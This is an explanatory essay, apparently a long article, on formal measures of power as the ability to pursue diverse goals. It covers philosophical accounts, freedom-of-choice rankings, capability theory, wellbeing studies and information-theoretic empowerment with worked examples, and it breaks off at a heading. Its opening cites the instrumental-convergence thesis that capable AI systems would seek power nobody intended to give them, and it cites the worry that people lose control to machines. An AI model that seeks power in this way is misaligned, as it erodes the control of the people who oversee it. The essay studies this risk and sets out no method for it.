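# Power as the Ability to Pursue Diverse Goals: Formal Definitions and Their Use in AI Safety and Wellbeing

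## What it means to define power as the ability to achieve goals

In one common sense of the word, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives power because it helps with nearly any goal. A person in physical restraints has little power because almost every goal becomes harder to achieve. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives both examples and turns the idea into a formula for artificial agents. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) calls "the ability to pursue diverse goals" essential for human wellbeing and uses a different formula. Others exist, and the formulas sometimes disagree about which of two situations gives a person or a machine more power.

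Most of the demand for a numerical measure of power comes from two worries about AI. The first is that AI systems may acquire power that nobody meant to give them. Much of this concern rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that power is useful for almost any final goal, so a capable system would seek it whatever its goals were. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines this thesis. Testing it requires some way to tell which of two actions leaves the system with more power. The second worry is that people may lose power, suddenly or gradually, as machines take over decisions. Turner connected the two worries in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he described the loss of human control over the future as a big part of AI risk. As a remedy, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes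 an AI system that protects human power, and designers of such a system would have to specify exactly what it should compute.

### Power to and power over

Social scientists and philosophers debated the meaning of power long before computer scientists did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sorts many of them into two camps. For Max Weber and Robert Dahl, power is something one person has over another. Dahl measured this power by how far one person can make another do things that the other would not have done anyway. For Thomas Hobbes, power is a person's present means to obtain some future good, which doesn't require a second person. Hanna Pitkin also thought of power as a capacity, and pointed to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". Turner also cited *pouvoir* when AXRP's host asked what power was.

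Two senses of power are usually labelled "power over" and "power to". In *On the Concept of Power*, Parietti (2015) considers it settled that power over is a kind of power to, because the ability to impose one's will on others is an ability. The political theorist Steven Lukes resisted this view in 1974 because he thought it hid the conflict that makes power interesting, but he accepted it in 2005. Thomas Wartenberg and others hold that the two are different concepts.

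The formulas from AI research measure *power to* directly and *power over* only indirectly. A jailer who locks a door has power over the prisoner, which the formula registers as a drop in the prisoner's own score. The formulas miss some of what interests Lukes, though. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), he describes a kind of power that works by shaping other people's desires and beliefs against their interests. A measure that covers all the goals a person might have stays the same when the person merely swaps one goal for another, so it would miss manipulation that changed only what people want. This is also an advantage, because someone who has learned to want only what she can get does not score as powerful just because she is content.

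How much the omission matters depends on the purpose of the measure. Hayward and Lukes report three reasons the philosopher Peter Morriss gave for needing concepts of power. For practical purposes, people want to know what they and others can bring about. Brian Barry's example was the CIA, which needs to know whom to bribe. For moral purposes, they want to know whom to hold responsible. For evaluative purposes, they want to know how far a social system lets citizens meet their own needs, free from the power of others. The AI formulas suit the practical and evaluative purposes but do little for the moral one, which Lukes cares about most. In a 2025 preface to his book, published by Circus Bazaar, he attributes social power to human agents and not to machines or algorithms. The formulas apply to anything for which a modeller can list available actions, so a machine can score highly without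 being an agent in Lukes's sense.

### Having an ability, using it, and being lucky

Dahl's definition allowed an observer to identify power only where someone visibly exercised it. Critics answered that a dominant person or group may have no need to act, and the mistake later got a name, which Parietti reports: the exercise fallacy. Lukes's wording is that power "is a potentiality, not an actuality". Turner and colleagues take the same line and cite Faridun Sattarov for it under the name of the dispositional view. Sattarov's example, according to a review of his book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Power and Technology*, is literacy: a person can read even while asleep. Sattarov himself is a pluralist. Alongside dispositional power he recognises episodes of power over someone, the systemic power of networks and institutions, and a constitutive power that creates the actors themselves.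 Turner and colleagues formalise only the dispositional kind. (The reviewer thought poorly of the book, but the distinction is older than the book and does not depend on it.)

If power is a disposition, observing what an agent does is not enough to measure it. An AI system that can switch off an electrical grid has that power even if it never uses it. A measure of power must cover what would happen if the system or person pursued each of many goals, most of which they will never have.

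Morriss also distinguished ability from what he called ableness. In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding (2008) considers this distinction important for measurement. A good swimmer in a locked cell has the ability to swim but lacks ableness, because she cannot swim now. The AI formulas measure ableness, since they score an agent in a particular situation.

A person can also get what they want without having power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses an essay in which Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. If Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful. Keith Dowding then defined power, "rather clumsily" by his own account, as the probability of getting what you want if you act,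 taken over all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. The AI formulas are close to this but differ in one large respect. They vary the person's own goals, whereas Dowding holds those fixed and varies everyone else's. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version also averages over the goals of the other people involved. Lukes and Haglund doubt the distinction between luck and power when advantages last, arguing that calling a lasting privilege luck overlooks the unequal power that maintains it.

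### The vocabulary of decision models

Parietti objects that nearly every definition of power is circular, because it defines power by what a person can do, and "can" already means "has the power to". Formal definitions do not really avoid this problem. They start with a list of actions available to the agent, which the modeller writes down, and then calculate what the agent can achieve with them. That is enough to measure power, though Parietti would presumably still not accept it as an account of what power is.

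A *state* is a situation the world can be in. In one state, for example, Ana is eighteen, has left school and has no job. An *action* is a choice she can make in that state, such as taking a job in a café or starting a year's training as an electrician. For each state and action, the model also gives the probability of each state that may follow. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action to take in every state, such as "train if there is a free place, otherwise take the café job".

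A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is in the light of some goal. Let the goal be income, with 0 for Ana's present state, 2 for each year in the café, 0 for the year of training and 3 for each year as an electrician. A *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward one year off counts γ times its size, a reward two years off γ² times, and so on. The *optimal value* of a state is then the most total discounted reward Ana could expect from it if she acted perfectly:

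$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\right]$$

Here π ranges over policies, and $s_t$ is Ana's state after t years, starting from s. Suppose for now that both jobs last indefinitely and that nobody fails the training. With γ = 0.9 the café is worth 18 and the training 24.3, so the optimal value is 24.3. With γ = 0.5 the café is worth 2 and the training 1.5, so Ana does best by choosing the café, even though her goal is the same.

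Decision theorists often assign utilities only to final outcomes instead of keeping a running total. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one trainee in five fails and goes to the café, then enrolling is a lottery with probability 0.8 on "electrician" and 0.2 on "café". An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to "electrician" and 0.5 to "café" has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 from enrolling. Tarsney's framework takes this approach. A choice situation and a strategy for it together determine a lottery, so the agent's options in a situation are represented by the set of lotteries available to it.

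Several of the formulas give results in bits. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such answers can identify one item out of eight, so a free choice among eight items is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Four shirts (2 bits) and eight pairs of trousers (3 bits) make 4 × 8 = 32 outfits, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

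### Three rooms with buttons

We can compare the formulas using a small example. There are three rooms and four possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 4. The person in each room must press one button once. She knows what every button does, nobody interferes, and the outcome is final.

| Room | Button | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
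| A | second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | second | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | only one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the main definitions of power can be used to score the following three rooms. In Room A, a person chooses between two certain outcomes. In Room B, the person chooses between two tosses of a fair coin, one that leads to outcome 1 or 2 and another that leads to outcome 3 or 4. Room C has a button and offers no choice.

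If the person values the four outcomes at $u_1$ to $u_4$, the best she can expect is $\max(u_1,u_2)$ in Room A, $\max\left(\tfrac{u_1+u_2}{2},\tfrac{u_3+u_4}{2}\right)$ in Room B, and $u_1$ in Room C. Room A is never worse than Room C, since it contains Room C's only button. Whether Room A is better than Room B depends on what she wants. Someone who wants only outcome 1 is certain to get it in A and has a 50% chance in B, while someone who wants only outcome 3 has no chance in A and a 50% chance in B.

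An occupant of Room C who happens to want outcome 1 gets it every time, but only by luck. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines a person's power over an outcome as the extent to which they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, so by that definition she has no power over outcome 1.

### Five choices behind every formula

Anyone who wants to turn the rooms into numbers has to settle five questions.

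1. Do goals appear in the formula at all? In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure they named empowerment, which is roughly the largest number of bits about an agent's choice of action that the later state of the world can carry. It needs no list of goals, which spares the modeller a good deal of trouble. Heitzig and Potham object that it therefore has no clear reading in terms of the capability to attain goals, which they regard as a key part of power.

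2. Which goals count, and for how much? Turner and colleagues average over a probability distribution of reward functions, and they note that the result is sensitive to the distribution. If the only goal that counts is to sit in a dead end, the dead end gets the top score. Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states, any one of which would satisfy the person. That matters in Room B, where no single outcome is certain but "3 or 4" is. The level of description matters too. The host of AXRP raised the case of a gas, where a goal could concern the temperature or the position of every molecule. Turner answered that the goals should be of the same type as the ones people would actually want pursued.

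3. Does the agent act perfectly? Optimal value assumes that it does, although Turner and colleagues also show how to relax the assumption. Heitzig and Potham start from a model of how people really behave, with habits, mistakes and limited information. Take the labels off the buttons in Room A, so that the occupant has to guess. Whichever of the two outcomes she wants, she now gets it half the time. A formula for a perfect and fully informed agent gives Room A the same score as before, and an AI system that used it would have no reason to put the labels back.

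4. How far ahead does the measure look? To someone who counts only what Ana can do this year, her training looks like a loss of options. A discount factor near 1 gives weight to what she can do afterwards. Tarsney's decision trees have no discounting and attach value only to the final outcome. The rooms cannot illustrate this choice, since everything in them is over after one press.

5. How do many goals become one number? One person can reach a single goal for certain, and another can reach either of two goals with an even chance. Add up the probabilities and both get 1. Square them first and the totals are 1 and 0.5, which favours certainty; take square roots first and they are 1 and about 1.4, which favours range. Heitzig and Potham introduced the contrast between two sure outcomes and two coin tosses to explain their own decision on this point. Tarsney argues that without knowledge of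 an agent's goals some options have no ranking by power at all. A single number ranks them anyway, and for those pairs the order comes from whoever chose the arithmetic.

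## Counting options: freedom of choice, capability and wellbeing

The simplest way to measure what a person can do is to count her options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, quote a rule of conduct from the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster that amounts to always acting to increase the number of choices. Economists have studied this idea as freedom of choice since the 1980s. They call a person's set of options her opportunity set, or *menu*, and usually assume that she can have any item on it just by choosing it.

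*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposed three conditions for deciding which of two finite menus gives more freedom.

1. Any two menus with a single item each give equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
2. Adding a second item to a one-item menu increases freedom.
3. If an item is on neither of two menus, adding it to both leaves their order unchanged. Taking it away again also leaves the order unchanged.

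If the ranking is also transitive, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then only one ranking meets all three conditions:

$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

In words, A gives at least as much freedom as B exactly when A has at least as many items.

An example comparing {train, bus} with {car, bicycle} shows most of the proof. By condition 1, {train} equals {car}, and adding the bus to both gives {train, bus} equals {car, bus}. Also by condition 1, {bus} equals {bicycle}, and adding the car to both gives {car, bus} equals {car, bicycle}. So {train, bus} equals {car, bicycle}, although the two menus have nothing in common. Repeating these steps shows that any two menus of the same size are equal. Condition 2 then puts {train, bus} above {train}, and adding the car to both puts {train, bus, car} above {train, car}. In the same way, any extra item moves a menu up.

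Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Their theorem was troubling because each condition looks harmless, yet together they force a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the conditions in turn to find which one was responsible. If adding a second item is only required not to reduce freedom, the only rankings left are counting and a trivial one that makes all menus equal. If, in addition, removing the same item from two menus may change their order, a third kind of ranking becomes possible, which counts items up to some ceiling and ignores the rest. None of these rankings can distinguish a good option from a bad one, so Foster blames condition 1. On his reading, counting is all that is left to an observer who knows only that the options differ, whereas most observers know more about them.

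### Worthless options and near-duplicates

The economist Amartya Sen objected to condition 1 with an example reproduced in the survey chapter *Ranking Sets of Objects*. Suppose he wants to go home from the office on foot. In one situation he may only hop there on one leg, and in another he may only walk normally. Under condition 1, the two situations give him equal freedom because each offers one option. Sen found this absurd for someone who would never choose to hop. The example also weakens the case for condition 2, because a person who may already walk gains little from permission to hop.

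Condition 3 is hard to accept when some options are near-duplicates. By condition 1, {train} and {blue bus} offer equal freedom of choice. If a red bus is added to both menus, condition 3 implies that {train, red bus} and {blue bus, red bus} also offer equal freedom, even though the options in the second menu differ only in colour.

A count also leaves out why an option is missing. In another example from the survey, a man cannot become a footballer, either because of a physical handicap or because the state has barred black players. The reason may matter, but he has the same careers to choose from in both cases.

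Revising the count to leave out options that nobody would want conflicts with condition 1. Jones and Sugden, who in 1982 anticipated much of Pattanaik and Xu's work, called an option significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. Adding a good apple to {rotten} therefore increases freedom, while adding a rotten apple to {good} does not change it. By condition 1, {rotten} and {good} offer equal freedom. It follows that {good, rotten} offers more freedom than {rotten} and also the same amount, which is a contradiction.

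In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option essential to a menu if removing it reduces freedom. They compare two menus by pooling them and counting how many of the pool's essential options each menu contains. If every option is always essential, this is the same as counting all the options. In other cases the ranking can be cyclic. For example, one menu might contain three bad cars, another a bicycle and a rail pass, and a third one good car that makes the bad cars pointless but does not replace the bicycle or the pass. The three bad cars then rank above the bicycle and pass by three essential options to two, the bicycle and pass rank above the good car by two to one, and the good car ranks above the three bad cars by one to zero.

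If the purpose is to measure the ability to achieve goals, condition 1 seems the right one to drop, because someone who can only have a rotten apple is badly placed for nearly any goal. The drawback is that once one-item menus can score differently, the measure is no longer purely about choice. It also reflects the quality of what a person gets, even when she has no choice.

### Tastes one might later have

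Economists normally value a menu of options by the utility of its best option, which they call the menu's indirect utility. On this view, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer is equally well off whether only engineering is open to her or every profession is, because the options she wouldn't choose add no value.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave a reason to value them anyway. He considered people for whom a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains, and for whom two menus together can be strictly better than either alone. A person with one fixed taste could never have the second preference, because the best item of the combined menu already belongs to one of the two. Kreps showed that such people behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. In its usual form, the value of a menu A is

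$$V(A)=\sum_{s} p_s \max_{x\in A} u_s(x)$$

where s ranges over the tastes the person might turn out to have, $p_s$ is the probability of each, and $u_s(x)$ is the value of item x to someone with that taste.

Foster's graduate, Jill, is undecided between teaching and engineering. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to come to prefer either one, and that the profession she prefers will be worth 10 to her and the other 6. Teaching alone is then worth 8, as is engineering alone, but the menu with both is worth 10. The second option adds 2 even though she will follow only one profession. The same formula gives no added value to a job she would dislike in either case, and almost none to a second teaching post nearly identical to the first.

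The formula also shows what counting options assumes. Suppose there are n options and n equally likely tastes, each assigning value 1 to a different option and 0 to the rest. The formula then gives a menu A the value |A|/n, which is the number of options in A divided by a constant. Counting therefore makes sense when a person is equally likely to want any one of the options and would have no use for a substitute, but few real menus meet these conditions.

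It is hard to know which tastes to include in Kreps's formula and how much weight to give them. A taste with probability 0.1 contributes as much as one with probability 0.2 and half the stakes, so a person's choices between menus do not separate probability from stakes. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) makes this point about the standard formulas and separates tastes from beliefs by letting choices depend on observable events. *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* (Gorno and Natenzon) shows that if a person never considers a larger menu worse, her preferences also fit those of an extreme pessimist who is unsure of her future tastes. Averaging over tastes is therefore one of several ways to interpret her choices.

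Foster avoids probabilities. On his *effective freedom* ranking, A gives at least as much freedom as B only if, for every taste the person might have, the best item in A is at least as good as the best item in B. His example is Kamala, who likes Bollywood films. She ranks four films in one order on nights when she wants dance scenes and no fights, and in exactly the reverse order on nights when she wants fights and no dancing. Every night, she would rather choose from the films at either end of that order than from the two in the middle, even though counting options makes the two menus equal.

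However, this method leaves many pairs of menus unranked. For example, it cannot compare a menu containing only one of Kamala's two middle films with a menu containing only the other. If the list of possible tastes includes every conceivable one, menu A ranks above menu B only when A contains everything in B and something more, which is a safe judgement but seldom useful.

### Diversity

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, begin with the features of the items instead of the tastes of the chooser. Their main application is to species conservation, but the method works for any set of things. An *attribute* is a feature that some items have and others lack, and each attribute A gets a weight $\lambda_A$. The diversity of a set S is the total weight of the attributes that at least one item in S has:

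$$v(S)=\sum_{A\,\cap\, S\neq\varnothing}\lambda_A$$

Here A also stands for the set of all items that have the attribute. An attribute counts once, however many items share it. Suppose rail travel has weight 10, road travel has weight 9, and the bus colours red and blue have weight 1 each. The train alone scores 10, and so does either bus alone. The two buses together score 11, while the train with one bus scores 20. A new item adds only the weight of attributes that nothing on the menu already has, so it never adds more to a menu than to a smaller part of that menu.

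Nehring and Puppe mention that the weights can also represent the value of keeping options open. If each attribute is treated as a goal that any item with the attribute would satisfy, the measure gives the total weight of the goals that a menu can satisfy. This is Kreps's formula for the case where each taste is for a single attribute. Heitzig and Potham similarly treat a goal as a set of states.

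Assigning the weights is laborious, since ten options have 1,023 possible attributes. There are at most 90 dissimilarities between pairs of options, but these do not always contain enough information to replace the weights. Nehring and Puppe's survey chapter *Diversity* gives an abstract counterexample, which can be restated in terms of jobs. Each job is described by four yes-or-no traits: well paid, outdoors, with people, and in the city. One job on the menu has none of these traits, a second is with people and in the city, and a third is well paid and with people. The fourth could be either outdoors and with people, or well paid and in the city. In both cases, any two jobs on the menu differ in exactly two traits. But in the second case all four jobs are indoors, so the menu offers no choice on that trait.

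van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several ways to build a freedom ranking from distances between options without using preferences, and each led to an impossibility result. Information about tastes or goals seems hard to do without. One place to look for it is the population, and Ammann and Puppe (2024), in *Preference Diversity*, use the attribute method to measure how much the preferences in a group of people vary.

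### Counting in the three rooms

If we count the outcomes that can occur in each room, Room A scores 2, Room B scores 4 and Room C scores 1. Room B scores highest, but its occupant can't choose an outcome, since each button only tosses a coin. If we replaced her two buttons with one that picked at random among a thousand outcomes, her score would rise to 1,000 even though she would have nothing left to decide.

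Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does not support this use of counting. Foster notes Walter Bossert's criticism that their approach assumes no uncertainty and complete control over what one gets. Under that assumption, Room B's menu has two items, both coin tosses. Counting buttons gives 2, 2 and 1, which is better. But a coin toss then counts as much as a sure thing, and Room A would still get a 2 if both its buttons led to the same outcome.

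We can apply Kreps's formula to uncertain outcomes by using expected values. Suppose a person is equally likely to have any of four tastes, and with each taste they value a different outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. In Room A, a person with either of two tastes is certain to get the outcome they want, and a person with either of the other two can't get it, so the room's value is 1/2. In Room B, a person with any of the four tastes has an even chance of getting the outcome they want, so the value is again 1/2. Room C scores 1/4. On this average, Room B's wider range exactly makes up for its unreliability. Heitzig and Potham want Room A to score higher than Room B.

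Much of ordinary life resembles Room B, because outcomes depend on other people as well as on chance. *Ranking Sets of Objects* illustrates this with two people who own some goods and can trade. Each person can be sure of consuming only what she already owns, or part of it, because anything else requires the other's consent. A menu of only these guaranteed bundles would leave out all the gains from trade, while a menu of everything that might happen would include trades the other person would never accept.

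### Capability

Sen wanted to judge how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. He called the things a person does and is her *functionings*, such as being well nourished, being able to read and taking part in the life of the community. Her *capability set* contains the combinations of functionings she could achieve, and in words that Foster quotes it reflects "the person's freedom to lead one type of life or another". If a mother could work full time or care for her child at home, but not both, her set includes each of those lives but not one that combines them.

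In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen wrote the capability set as

$$Q=\{\,f(c(x)) : x\in X,\ f\in F\,\}$$

X is the set of bundles of goods that the person can obtain. The function c maps a bundle to its useful characteristics, such as the transport a bicycle provides. F is the set of ways the person can turn characteristics into functionings. Two people can own the same bicycle and differ greatly in F. One of them may be unable to use her legs, live where custom forbids women to cycle, or have no passable road outside her door. Writers on capability call such differences *conversion factors* and sort them into personal, social and environmental ones. These factors are why Sen refused to measure advantage by income or goods.

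A capability set is a menu of possible lives, so the problems with ranking menus also apply to it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum avoided some of them by naming the capabilities that matter most. Her list has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Unlike a count of options, her approach sets minimums. She argues that a just society owes every citizen at least a threshold level of each capability, and that plenty of one does not make up for too little of another.

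Sen also held that the ability to choose one's life matters in itself. His best-known example compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both are undernourished, but the one who fasts could eat. A sceptic can reply that fasting and starving are different activities, so a finer description of what each person does already captures the difference. Sen accepted that one could describe functionings this way.

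*Ranking Sets of Objects* lists five reasons for valuing freedom of choice. It helps people get what they now want, and it protects them if their wants change. John Stuart Mill thought that it makes society more diverse and that making choices develops a person's faculties. Robert Nozick thought that a life has meaning only if the person shapes it. The survey treats only this last reason as a claim that freedom of choice is valuable in itself. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues against such claims, using five conditions and a counterexample. The dispute affects how we judge a guardian who always picks exactly what his ward would have picked. He takes nothing from her if choice is valuable only for satisfying wants, but a great deal if it is valuable in itself or because choosing develops a person.

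Sen and Nussbaum both distrust satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing because people adapt to deprivation. A woman who has never had the chance of an education may report that she doesn't miss it. Such *adaptive preferences* are one reason critics reject economists' practice of judging welfare by whether people's preferences are satisfied. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli, 2022) reviews this debate. Capability avoids the problem only if an option's value does not depend on what the person now wants. Sen's example of hopping home is awkward for him here because it appeals to his own preferences. Jones and Sugden instead ask what reasonable people in the person's position might prefer.

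Someone then has to decide what is reasonable, which invites the charge of paternalism. Nussbaum answers that governments should secure capabilities and leave functionings to the individual. For example, food must be available, but anyone may fast. This protects people from having a way of life forced on them, but it doesn't settle who writes the list of capabilities. Sen declined to fix one and preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. Heitzig and Potham take inspiration from Sen but consider a list of fundamental capabilities difficult to compile, so they use a wide range of possible goals and treat them all alike. The objection about hopping home therefore applies to their measure too, unless the modeller leaves such goals out.

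A more basic difficulty in measuring capability is that statistics record what people actually do, while most of the lives in a capability set are never led. The Human Development Index, to which Sen contributed, combines health, education and income. These are mostly achievements and resources, so researchers have to infer from them what people could have done.

### Evidence on choice, control and wellbeing

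Much of the evidence from large surveys rests on one World Values Survey question, which asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. Paolo Verme's *Happiness, Freedom and Control* (2009) pooled answers from more than 260,000 people in 84 countries and found that this rating predicted life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion did. *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), by Ronald Inglehart and colleagues, found that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and that it rose more where people's sense of free choice had grown.

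These correlations are strong, but they cannot show that more freedom makes people happier. Cheerful people may feel freer, and good health and a decent income may raise both ratings. Countries where the sense of freedom grew were often also becoming richer and more democratic. The surveys also did not count options or map capability sets. Respondents rated only how much choice and control they felt they had, without separating the two, so someone who has adapted to having few options may give a high rating.

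An experiment can rule out some of these explanations. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin divided 91 residents of an American nursing home by floor. Staff told residents of one floor that they were responsible for their own daily lives, and let them choose a plant to look after and a film night. Staff told residents of the other floor that they would be taken care of, gave them a plant that the nurses watered and assigned them a film night. The first group became more active and reported being happier. Eighteen months later 7 of its 47 members had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. The difference in deaths is often quoted, but a published correction reduced it to borderline significance, and with only two floors any other difference between them could have contributed. The improvement in mood and activity is better supported. The first group mainly gained control over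 small matters, and the number of options open to them hardly grew. Salge and colleagues cite related work by Martin Seligman on learned helplessness, which concerns people whose actions seem to make no difference, and a study in which people doing a control task associated low influence over the outcome with frustration.

Other experiments varied the number of options directly. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known ones in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). In a Californian grocery, they set up a tasting booth with either 24 jams or 6. The large display stopped 60% of passers-by, compared with 40% for the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. As a share of all passers-by, under 2% bought jam when there were 24 and 12% when there were 6. In a laboratory experiment, students who chose a chocolate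 from 6 were more satisfied with it than students who chose from 30. When offered chocolates or money as payment, 48% of the first group took chocolates, compared with 12% of the second. Students who were given a chocolate without any choice were the least satisfied, so the study found that having some choice raised satisfaction, but having a lot raised it less.

Later work showed that large menus do harm only under some conditions. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger menu was almost zero, though results varied widely between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants to explain the variation. Large menus did harm when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people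 did not know what they wanted, or they had to choose something instead of just browsing.

Choice overload is compatible with the assumption that a larger menu gives at least as much freedom. A shopper offered 24 jams can still buy any of the six on the small display, and if she buys nothing, the reason is how she chooses. Counting options and Kreps's formula both assume that people pick the best item without effort or error. In a more realistic model, an extra option can reduce what she achieves, and there can be a best menu size.

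## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can shape the future

Counting outcomes gave Room B the highest score because the count included differences that only the coin makes. Empowerment excludes them. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined it as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel. Roughly, this is the most that someone who sees only the result could learn about what the agent chose to do. They mainly wanted a utility function that would suit any body in any surroundings, rather than a measure of power, because designers of artificial agents usually had to write and tune a new function for each task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared.

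### Mutual information and channel capacity

The definition uses three quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The *entropy* of an uncertain result S is the average uncertainty about it, in bits, before anyone sees it:

$$H(S)=-\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. When the result is certain, the entropy is 0.

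*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If A is the agent's action and H(S|A) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once A is known, then

$$I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A)$$

If the occupant of Room B presses one of the two buttons with equal probability, an observer who doesn't know which one she pressed faces four equally likely outcomes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Once the observer learns which button it was, two equally likely outcomes remain, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the button carries 1 bit of information about the outcome. This relation is symmetric, so the outcome also carries 1 bit about the button, which is enough here to identify the one she pressed.

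Mutual information depends on how often she presses each button. If she always presses the first, the observer learns nothing new about her choice from the outcome, although she still has two buttons. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any mixture of choices could produce, so it doesn't depend on how often she actually presses each one. Shannon used it for noisy telegraph and telephone lines, where it is the highest rate at which messages can get through reliably. In the rooms, the equivalent is an occupant trying to send a message to a friend outside who sees only the outcomes.

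The empowerment of a state s is this capacity, with the agent's action as the input and what its sensors later register, S′, as the output:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Room A has an empowerment of 1 bit, since each outcome reveals which button she pressed. Room B also has 1 bit, and Room C has 0. A single button that picks at random among a thousand outcomes scores 0, because the observer's uncertainty is about 10 bits whether or not he knows that she pressed it. Two buttons that lead to the same outcome also score 0. Empowerment therefore avoids both errors of counting. Rooms A and B still score the same, as they did under Kreps's average, but for a different reason. Room B's unreliability doesn't lower its empowerment, because the results of its two buttons never overlap.

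In a deterministic world the formula becomes a count. Each action has one result, so no uncertainty remains once the action is known, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the result. Entropy is highest when all the possible results are equally likely. An agent that can reach N distinguishable states could mix its actions to make them so, which gives

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\log_2 N$$

Klyubin and his co-authors first illustrated this with a maze in which an agent can step north, east, south or west or stay put. On an open floor, the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions lead to only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. At the end of a long corridor, the agent can reach 6 squares, so its empowerment is about 2.6 bits. When nothing is random, empowerment therefore ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does if reachable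 states are treated as the items on the menu.

### A worked example with noise

With noise, the best mixture of actions is usually not obvious. The standard way to find it is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which starts from any mixture that uses every action and improves it in rounds. Suppose Room A develops a fault. The first button still always gives outcome 1, but the second now gives outcome 2 only half the time and outcome 1 otherwise.

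Each round has two steps. The first step scores each button by how far its results stand out from the average results of the current mixture:

$$d_a=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

If she presses both buttons equally often, outcome 1 occurs with probability 0.75 and outcome 2 with probability 0.25. The first button's score is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. The second button's score is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208. The average of the scores, weighted by how often she presses each button, is the mutual information, 0.311 bits.

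The second step multiplies each button's probability by $2^{d_a}$ and rescales the products to add up to 1. This raises the first button's probability from 0.5 to 0.536, because its results are more distinctive. The next round starts from the new probabilities.

| Round | Probability of first button | Score of first button | Score of second button | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
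| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

In the limit both buttons have the same score, and no change to the mixture helps. The faulty room has an empowerment of 0.322 bits, down from 1. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) informally describes empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states that an agent can bring about. Since 2 to the power 0.322 is 1.25, the fault has reduced the occupant's effective number of options from 2 to 1.25.

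### A score for situations

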